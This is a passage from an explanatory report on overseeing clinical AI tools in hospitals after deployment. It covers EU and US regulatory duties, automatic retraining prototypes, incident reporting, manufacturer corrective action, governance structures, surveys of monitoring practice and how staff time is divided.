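A hospital that alters the tool itself may take on the manufacturer's duties under the MDR, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). It may later also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act if it makes a "substantial modification". The original company will then stop being the system's provider under that Act, but the European Commission's *Article 25* still requires it to hand over technical documents, explain known failure modes and give access for testing.

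It is unclear how small a change can trigger the AI Act's rule on substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. CERRE gives the example of an employer that lowers a recruitment tool's cut-off through the supplier's own settings screen, or retrains the tool on recent data of the same kind. Either change could alter the risks. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines. The hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer to state the permitted thresholds in the instructions, and get written agreement before changing anything else.

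#### Changing the worklist and keeping the tool

Some failures need a change in how people work. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool did not prioritise the scan of a child with a brain bleed. Withdrawing the tool would have removed a benefit for adults without getting children's scans read any sooner, so the department instead set its reporting system to move every child's head CT to the top of the list, whether or not it looked abnormal.

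The hospital could do this on its own authority because the change did not alter the device. The drawback is that healthy children's scans go ahead of scans from adults with suspected bleeds. If children made up 5% of 500 weekly scans, the rule would add 25 scans to the about 67 that the tool already flags each week. A hospital with many more children would need a different rule.

The College also recommends a second safeguard, such as having radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist. This would catch a child whose scan had not moved up the list. The case is only an illustration, not evidence that the remedy works, so a real department should compare children's waiting times before and after the change. But the underlying risk is real. The College cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about an AI tool that missed a bleed in a child, and a study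 that found suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

### Can the software correct itself?

Researchers have built prototypes that retrain a model when its accuracy falls. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system in which a large language model coordinates this process. The system runs an imaging model on new scans, compares its results with those from the original test, and retrains it if any accuracy measure has dropped by more than 5%.

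They tested the system on 18 models and five public collections of MRI, CT and X-ray images. It retrained eight of the models, taking about five minutes for each. One was a COVID-19 detector for chest CT that recognised only 17.5% of the images in one of its two categories, down from 92%. After retraining, all its performance measures were within 2.5% of their original values. A model for detecting enlarged hearts on X-rays recovered almost as well, but another model for the same task recovered only partly.

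This was a weak test of drift because only the heart X-rays were split into older and newer images. In the other four collections, the "new" scans were a random share of the same data. Six of the eight models the system retrained came from these four collections, where no scanner or patient group had changed. A drop from 92% to 17.5% is also hard to explain by random sampling, and an engineer would want to find the cause before retraining.

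The system needs confirmed diagnoses for the new scans, which hospitals often lack. Tzanis and Klontzas also did not directly test for catastrophic forgetting, in which a retrained model loses the ability to recognise cases it used to handle, such as a rare type of bleed. They recommend that a person approve each update.

*Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its model classifies images of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from patients with lupus by whether they show proliferative damage. The model learns from a new image only if the image resembles its training data and its confidence in its prediction is high, and it uses that prediction as the label. The system keeps the retrained version only if no accuracy measure has fallen by more than 5%.

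They demonstrated this with five images, adding one at a time. The AUC stayed at about 0.92 and accuracy at 89%, but every retrained version had lower sensitivity than the original model. The original found 161 of the 257 proliferative images in the test set, and the retrained versions found between 154 and 157. These falls of 2.5% to 4.4% were within the allowance, but such losses could add up over repeated updates.

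A more basic problem is that the method's filter rejects unfamiliar images, which are the kind that drift produces. If the model is confidently wrong about a familiar-looking image, it learns its own mistake. The new images also came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment did not test whether the method can cope with drift. Daouk and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may reject unusual cases, and suggest human review as a way to learn from those cases.

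The main argument for automatic correction is speed, because patients depend on a weakened tool while people investigate. But retraining is the right fix only if the model needs fixing. If the hospital had started sending the wrong images by mistake, retraining would adapt the model to those images and hide the routing fault. Automatic correction at each site would also leave every hospital with a different version, making it harder for the manufacturer to compare complaints.

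Automatic retraining would save little time, because even if the retraining takes five minutes, the head-CT department needs about four weeks to collect 200 cases of bleeding for a test. A sensible compromise is for software to prepare a new version and a test report, and for the manufacturer to decide whether to release that version.

### Reporting incidents

Hospitals' reporting duties depend on where they are and on how badly a patient was hurt.

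| | What the hospital reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | Within 10 working days |
| United States | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Within 10 working days |
| European Union | Suspected serious incidents; the MDR encourages reports, and national law may require them | National authority | Depends on national rules |
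| Great Britain | Injuries, near misses, and wrong or delayed diagnoses; official guidance, not a legal duty | Regulator and manufacturer | As soon as possible |

American hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary of these reports. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, they do not have to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody, even one that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They can report it voluntarily.

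British guidance is broader. The MHRA, the UK device regulator, asks hospitals to report an event if the device may have contributed to it and a repeat could lead to death or a serious decline in health. Staff in England and Wales report through the Yellow Card website or app. The MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device* lists the separate reporting systems for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The British Society of Interventional Radiology (BSIR) advises staff not to delay a first report while they gather more information.

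In the EU, the AI Act will require hospitals to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. For medical devices, Article 73 limits these reports to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a bleed missed by the software should normally be reported under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The Act will also require hospitals to suspend a tool that may present a risk and, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, to inform the supplier and the authority. This duty suits drift better than incident reporting does because it applies even if no patient has been injured.

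#### Why drift rarely fits the form

An incident report usually describes one event with one device, but drift changes how often errors happen. If the head-CT tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses ten bleeds a week instead of five, and nobody can tell which five are due to drift. Harm is also usually indirect. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* says harm may come from what professionals or patients do, or fail to do, after seeing the software's result. If a radiologist reads the scan in time to prevent any injury, an American hospital does not have to report the missed bleed.

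Two European provisions come closer to describing drift. Article 88 of the MDR requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk (Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). But manufacturers can detect such a trend only if hospitals report minor errors to them. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the AI Act counts failure to maintain the performance stated in the technical documentation as a malfunction. That would include a confirmed fall in sensitivity below the stated level.

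Low numbers of reports are poor evidence of safety. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported that the regulator had searched its Yellow Card database and found no incidents involving AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. This could mean that the tools rarely cause harm, or that doctors correct the errors without reporting them. The regulator still wants to hear about suspected inaccuracies.

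For the fault on scanner B, the hospital should file an individual report for the patient who got worse. It can describe all 16 missed bleeds in a second report, with the dates, software versions, kernel and usual miss rate. The College suggests using its AI registry to find other hospitals with the same tool, so the department can warn any that might be planning a similar kernel change. Clinicians should tell patients if their diagnosis was late, and the emergency department needs to know when the tool is working again.

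### How the findings reach the manufacturer's CAPA process

An email about the missing flags is enough to start the manufacturer's investigation, because US rules define a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device's performance, safety or certain other qualities. The manufacturer must decide whether the complaint describes something it has to report. It normally has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. According to the FDA, the limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

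A useful complaint includes enough information for the company to reproduce the fault. The head-CT department sends the AI version and threshold, the date of the kernel change, the weekly counts for both scanners, and both versions of the 24 scans with patients' identities removed. Without the matched scans, the company could reasonably reply that a tool with 90% sensitivity is bound to miss some bleeds.

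The company opens a corrective and preventive action (CAPA). As an immediate correction, it warns hospitals that use the same scanner model. It then finds that its header check covers slice thickness but not the kernel, and that its test set contained no scans made with the softer kernel. As corrective action, it makes the software reject unsupported kernels and adds such scans to the test set. As preventive action, it looks for the same gap with other manufacturers' scanners. It also adds this hazard to the risk file.

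The company may need to correct every installed copy, and regulators may treat this as a recall. Hospitals do not necessarily have to stop using a recalled device, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, so the notice should state whether they can continue and under what conditions.

To check that the fix works, the company runs the 24 scans through the new version. The new version should reject all those made with the soft kernel and still flag 22 of those made with the old kernel. The company then tracks rejection and flag rates at several hospitals for a few months, because the stricter check could reject scans that the tool used to handle well.

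The hospital should keep its incident open until the manufacturer has explained the cause in writing. If the instructions had already excluded the soft kernel, the hospital also needs its own corrective action, because someone changed the scanner without checking which AI tools depended on it.

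## Organising oversight in the hospital

To prevent faults like the one on scanner B, staff need to know who keeps the list of tools, who must be told about a scanner change and who can switch a tool off. A hospital can assign this work to a hospital-wide committee, a radiology-led group, a regional service shared with other hospitals, a supplier's platform or a combination of these.

### Four structures

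North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Newport, Vermont, set up a hospital-wide AI committee despite having no data science department. In early 2025 it was considering an AI scribe, and doctors asked whether patients had to consent to its use. The ethics committee recommended asking patients for consent and creating a permanent group to set AI policy. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes the resulting committee, whose members come from clinical care, IT, clinical informatics, operations, compliance and medical ethics. Some had little experience of AI when they joined.

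Anyone who wants a new tool fills in a form that covers its purpose, data, risks and cost, and names the person who will own the tool. The supplier answers questions about validation, bias testing and drift. The committee then makes a written recommendation to approve, approve with conditions or defer. Administrative tools that are not used in decisions about patients get a faster review. Once a tool is in use, the hospital re-evaluates it every year and after major upgrades, and the owner reports the results to the committee.

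Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article. The article gives no figures for how many tools the committee has reviewed or how long reviews take. The listed outcomes do not include outright refusal, and there is no procedure for retiring a tool.

A radiology-led group has more of the expertise that imaging AI needs. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a typical group of radiologists, informatics leaders, and compliance, quality and IT staff. The group reviews the supplier's evidence, sets the local tests and oversees each tool until the hospital retires it. Radiologists at Derby and Burton showed why such expertise matters when they ran a breast-screening product in shadow mode and judged it unsafe. One drawback is that the people who chose a tool may also judge it. A radiology group also has no authority over a sepsis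 model on the wards.

In the UK, hospitals could share the work of overseeing AI through imaging networks, which are regional groups of radiology departments. One radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) wanted networks to govern AI so that individual hospital trusts would not be overstretched. Another warned that instructions from a regional body may not match what a local department needs. Networks could also buy tools jointly and build shared test sets. Six Canadian sites, including the Montreal Heart Institute, already use the same software, PACS-AI.

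A supplier's platform connects several AI products to the hospital's systems and may provide usage logs and performance dashboards. OLVG in Amsterdam relied on the supplier of its patient record system for much of the infrastructure behind its own prediction model. Relying on the record supplier suits imaging AI less well. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025. Of those, 73% got it only from sources other than their record supplier, so a dashboard limited to the record supplier's own models would not cover their imaging tools.

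The table compares the four structures. The ratings are judgements, since no study has compared them directly.

| | Hospital-wide committee | Radiology-led group | Regional service | Supplier's platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Clinicians, IT, compliance, ethics, operations | Radiologists, medical physicists, radiographers, IT | Specialists for the region and a contact at each hospital | Supplier's staff and a local administrator |
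| Purchase | Approves or refuses | Recommends | Negotiates for several hospitals | Offers a catalogue |
| Go-live | Checks that testing is complete | Runs the tests and sets limits | Provides test sets and expert help | Connects the tool |
| Monitoring | Reviews reports | Reviews charts and audits; can suspend a tool | Compares hospitals and warns them | Collects and displays data |
| Retirement | Decides | Recommends | Advises all its hospitals | Disconnects the tool |
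| Speed | Slow, unless it has a fast track | Fast | Slow to buy, fast to spread a warning | Fast |
| Expertise | Broad but shallow | Deep in imaging | Deep, but further from local practice | Deep in the software, weak on local patients |
| Independence | Good | Moderate | Good | Poor |

For most hospitals, it is sensible to have a committee decide which tools to buy and retire, and a radiology group test and monitor the imaging tools. Someone who is available every day needs the power to suspend a tool, because a committee that meets every two months can't respond promptly when a monitoring chart shows an alarm.

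The committee also has to deal with AI that nobody requested. Batchelder and Dale point out that it may arrive in an upgrade to software the hospital already owns. Other departments may want to use an approved tool for something new. Coombs and colleagues advise checking the tool's intended use in the inventory, then either blocking the request or testing the new use as if it were a new tool.

### What professional bodies ask for

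#### The Royal College of Radiologists

In its March 2026 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists sets out four steps for UK departments.

1. *Make an inventory.* It records the company, the product's brand name, the current version, and the years in which the department installed the product and that version.
2. *Decide what to monitor.* The College divides this into people, process and product.
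3. *Set up data collection.* As well as running audits, departments track disagreements between AI and radiologists, look for patterns in the errors and get reports on processing times and failures from suppliers.
4. *Act on problems.* Staff report incidents, ask the supplier for an explanation, discuss errors at the department's learning meetings and share what they find with other hospitals.

For the head-CT tool, the second step might produce this plan:

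| Area | Question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do staff use the tool as intended? | Share of staff with training; a yearly spot check of what they think a missing alert means |
| Process | Does the tool receive every suitable scan and return results promptly? | Results as a share of eligible scans; minutes from scan to result |
| Product | Does the tool find bleeds? | Weekly flag rate; sensitivity and PPV at each audit |

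A department that monitored only the product would have missed the problem in the College's example of the child's head CT.

The College wants the depth of monitoring to match the risk, so that checking a tool doesn't use up the time it saves. It also lists questions to ask suppliers. One of the most useful is who produces the monitoring data when a platform company and several AI companies are involved, because each may assume another is doing it. The guidance is voluntary, but the law requires the inventory for software used with ionising radiation.

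#### The European Society of Radiology

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Society of Radiology agreed on the 12 statements it published in December 2025. The society used a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts vote on written statements, the organisers revise those that fail, and the experts vote again. Two specialists drafted 13 statements. Of 16 invited experts, 14 completed both rounds, scoring each statement from 1 to 5. A statement passed if at least 75% of the experts scored it 4 or 5. Eight passed in the first round and four more after revision.

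| No. | Statement, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | Imaging professionals do not know enough about the surveillance rules or their own duties |
| 2 | Surveillance should include a platform where hospitals can see performance data and report events |
| 3 | Departments or hospitals should collect data systematically and not depend on individual doctors to volunteer |
| 4 | Every hospital that uses a device should be able to request pooled performance data |
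| 5 | Surveillance must be ready when the device goes live and cover any function added later |
| 6 | Suppliers must review the data periodically, for example every 6–12 months, and present the results to hospitals |
| 7 | Some uses need extra data, such as images reconstructed without AI for comparison |
| 8 | Suppliers must show baseline accuracy with its uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval |
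| 9 | Hospitals should consider telling referring clinicians or patients about serious problems and how they were resolved |
| 10 | The platform should preferably record users' feedback and show it to colleagues in the same institution |
| 11 | Common technical standards should allow shared platforms to monitor products from several suppliers |
| 12 | Where products share a delivery platform, their monitoring data should preferably appear in one place |

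Most of these statements would create work for suppliers, but the Society invited only members of two of its own groups to vote. The statements are expert opinion and aren't binding, although some overlap with legal duties. Statement 8 would probably help hospitals most. If an audit shows that the software detected 46 of 50 bleeds, the department can't tell whether that is normal unless it knows the expected sensitivity and how precisely the supplier measured it.

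Some evidence supports the first statement. Cuocolo and colleagues cite a survey of the Society's members in which only 29% of those who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with device law and surveillance.

#### American recognition, registry and guidance

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched a recognition programme called ARCH-AI in June 2024 (ACR, 2024). To take part, a radiology facility needs a governance group, an inventory, security checks, a process for choosing and testing tools, and ongoing monitoring. The criteria also include sending data to Assess-AI, the ACR's registry. Coombs and two co-authors call the criteria intentionally non-prescriptive, so each facility can design its own committee and procedures. Two of these three writers work for the ACR.

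A facility earns ARCH-AI recognition from the American College of Radiology by attesting that it meets the criteria. The college's *ARCH-AI* page says the programme "ensures" that facilities use AI safely and effectively, but self-declaration cannot establish that. The badge shows that a department has committed itself to certain procedures, not that its tools are accurate. Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern, became the first participant outside the United States, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACR names University Hospital of Bern first international ARCH AI Site* (2026).

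A stricter scheme may follow. *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the ACR plans formal accreditation and expects its council to approve the programme in spring 2027. In April 2026 the ACR was also developing a practice parameter for imaging AI, similar to those it uses as the basis for accrediting CT and MRI services.

Assess-AI collects each tool's results, the matching radiology reports and details of the scans after software at the hospital removes patients' identities. A language model extracts the findings from the reports, and the registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agree. Hospitals can compare their figures with national ones, filter them by scanner and software version, and re-identify cases of disagreement locally to review the images. The registry measures agreement, not accuracy, so it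 has the same weakness as any audit based on reports by radiologists who have seen the AI's result.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. This guidance covers all clinical AI and recommends that hospitals have a governance structure, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events and staff training. Like ARCH-AI and Assess-AI, it is voluntary.

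### What hospitals actually do

In 2024, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation, and most of those had no continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which took the 58.1% figure from an American Hospital Association survey.

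The 58% figure counts only the hospitals that answered "all" or "most" in the survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the questions, which asked hospitals that used predictive models what share of those models they had evaluated with their own data for accuracy, for bias, and for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and don't know. About 20% of hospitals answered "some" or "few", which brings the total to 79%. Another 18% didn't know, and about 3% answered "none".

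The survey's AI questions did not mention drift detection, so they can't support the second part of the review's claim. A hospital could also answer "all" after checking each model once, shortly after installation. The 58% therefore understates the share of hospitals that do any monitoring and probably overstates the share that monitor continuously.

The results varied by type of hospital:

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Of those, evaluated or monitored all or most models after implementation |
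|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 53% |
| Medium (100–399 beds) | 80% | 61% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in a system is twice as wide as the gap between small and large hospitals. These comparisons don't adjust for other differences, but they suggest that access to shared staff matters more than the number of beds.

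Two-thirds of the hospitals (66%) said that a committee or task force for predictive AI was accountable for evaluation, and 60% named department leaders. Three-quarters named more than one party, which can provide a second check or lead each party to leave the work to another. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and such hospitals will struggle to report a model's faults.

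About half of the surveyed hospitals replied, usually through their chief information officer, and nobody checked the answers. The survey covered models that show results in or through the patient record, such as sepsis and readmission scores, so it is weak evidence about radiology, where a head-CT tool may send its results straight to the reading list.

#### Interviews with radiologists

For imaging, Chow and colleagues approached 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and interviewed 16 between April and June 2024, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation.

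The most common method was manually comparing past AI results with radiology reports. Only one radiologist described using software to read the reports. Some departments let radiologists save wrong or interesting cases to a folder, or report them through a form opened with a QR code. Two interviewees had surveyed referring clinicians, patients or other users.

Lack of time and money was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the work unpaid, without even having the time recognised. The interviewees also named these obstacles:

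- colleagues who don't record errors consistently;
- missing data on ethnicity and other patient characteristics, which makes bias hard to check;
- suppliers that offer no advice on monitoring;
- slow approval for sharing data with suppliers;
- too little training;
- no agreed definition of an AI adverse event;
- doubts about whether software can read reports reliably.

Several departments had considered or tried an "agree or disagree" button. One radiologist objected that people tend to click only when the AI is wrong, which biases the results. Another pointed out that hospitals buy AI to reduce radiologists' work, and an extra click for every scan adds to it.

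The sample is small and probably more engaged with AI than most radiologists. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16 interviewees. Practice may have improved since 2024. But if people with a particular interest in AI had so little monitoring, ordinary departments at the time probably had less.

### Who pays for monitoring

The Royal College acknowledges that monitoring needs infrastructure, expertise and funding, but doesn't say in its guidance who should provide the money. In practice the hospital usually pays, often through unbudgeted staff time.

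The Stanford audit of two models took 115 hours. At that rate, auditing ten tools once a year would take roughly 575 hours, or about a third of a full-time job. Imaging audits could take less time if software sorts the reports, or more if experts have to reread many scans.

Small hospitals have less to spend. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market-research company. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8% for large health systems and 2.3% for small hospitals, whose budgets are also smaller. Market research is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but the gap between large and small hospitals fits the national survey.

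The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that a technology gap at rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable patients can become a gap in care. Requiring every hospital to employ a data scientist could widen the technology gap, because small hospitals might give up useful tools. Exempting small hospitals from monitoring would also be unfair, because their patients would have less protection from a tool whose performance had drifted.

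A small hospital can keep the work manageable by buying fewer tools and choosing ones that a larger hospital nearby already monitors. It can chart flag rates and failed scans itself, review a sample of flagged cases by hand, and rely on a network or registry to measure sensitivity. It still needs someone on site to report scanner changes. If it can't arrange even this level of oversight for a tool that affects urgent care, it should not use the tool.

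### Should suppliers monitor their own products?

Suppliers already have to monitor their products, and it would be wasteful for 200 hospitals to build separate dashboards for the same product. But a supplier has a commercial reason to set generous limits or to blame local conditions. One radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues did not want suppliers to "mark their own homework". Most interviewees thought that suppliers and hospitals should share the responsibility.

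A reasonable division of responsibility is for the supplier to build and pay for the monitoring system, and for the hospital to choose the limits and independently check a sample of results. The contract should let the hospital export its raw scores and results, so that it can test the supplier's figures and keep its baseline if it changes platforms.

Two of the interviewees thought that suppliers should compensate hospitals for performance data, for example with a discount or paid research time. This seems fair, because the supplier would otherwise get expert review for free. The compensation should depend on whether the hospital sends complete data, not on the results.

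#### The case for pooled registries

A registry can detect problems that no single hospital has enough cases to find. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 91% to 81% takes about 185 patients with the disease in each period. A hospital that sees five such patients a month would need just over three years to collect that many, while forty similar hospitals pooling their cases would need less than a month.

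But pooling can hide a local fault. If sensitivity at one of the 40 hospitals fell from 91% to 61%, the pooled figure would drop by less than one percentage point. A registry therefore has to report results by hospital, scanner and software version as well as overall, and hospitals still need their own charts.

Assess-AI holds performance data, while the Royal College's registry records which hospitals use which products. Chow and colleagues noted in 2025 that the College's registry did not capture performance. In *Guiding AI in radiology*, the European Society of Radiology suggests that the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing health data, could eventually support surveillance across the population, and says that European Commission funding would help significantly.

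The main weakness of voluntary registries is that well-organised hospitals are the most likely to join. Their results may look better than those of hospitals that don't monitor, so a good national average would not show that a product is safe everywhere. Public funding to connect small hospitals to the registries would reduce this bias and share the cost more fairly.

### Dividing the work in a hospital with ten tools

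In this example, a mid-sized hospital has ten AI tools, of which seven are imaging tools and three are prediction models in its patient record. Ten is realistic, since US hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of nine of the 16 uses that Richwine and colleagues asked about. The hours are estimates for a normal year, after the tools have gone live.

| Who | Duties | Powers | Hours a year |
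|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director | Secures the budget; reports to the board twice a year | Settles disputes; can withdraw any tool | 12 |
| AI committee (eight members, six meetings) | Reviews requests, new uses and each tool's yearly report | Approves, refuses or retires tools | 96 |
| Clinical director of the department using the tool | Reviews alarms and audit results | Suspends and restarts the tool; names a deputy for nights and weekends | 24 |
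| Clinical owner, one for each tool | Sets acceptance limits; reviews disputed cases; trains users | Recommends a change, suspension or retirement | 200 |
| Monitoring lead, such as a medical physicist | Keeps the inventory; checks charts; runs audits; investigates alarms | Can demand data and call an urgent review | 500 |
| IT staff and imaging engineers | Maintain data feeds and logs; give four weeks' notice of scanner and protocol changes | Can delay a change until someone has checked the AI | 120 |
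| Quality and safety lead | Files incident reports; checks that audits and corrective actions are complete | Can take a concern straight to the medical director | 48 |
| Supplier | Sends performance reports every six months, release notes and explanations of faults | None over clinical use | Set by contract |

The hospital's share comes to 1,000 hours, or about 60% of a full-time job. The monitoring lead does half of this work and needs about a day and a half a week for it in their job plan. The lead and the clinical owners have 700 hours between them, enough for the 575 hours of audits and about an hour a month of other checks on each tool. They should spend more of that time on tools that affect urgent care than on low-risk ones.

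The quality lead should not report to the radiology department, because part of the job is to notice when the department has postponed an audit or explained away an alarm. Every role needs a named deputy. The board needs only one page listing the tools, overdue audits, suspensions, serious incidents and any tool without an owner.

To retire a tool, the committee sets a date, and the clinical owner tells everyone who relied on it, including the emergency department. IT staff disconnect the tool and preserve its logs, and the monitoring lead records the date in the inventory. For the first few weeks, the clinical owner should check that staff have stopped treating the absence of an alert as reassurance.
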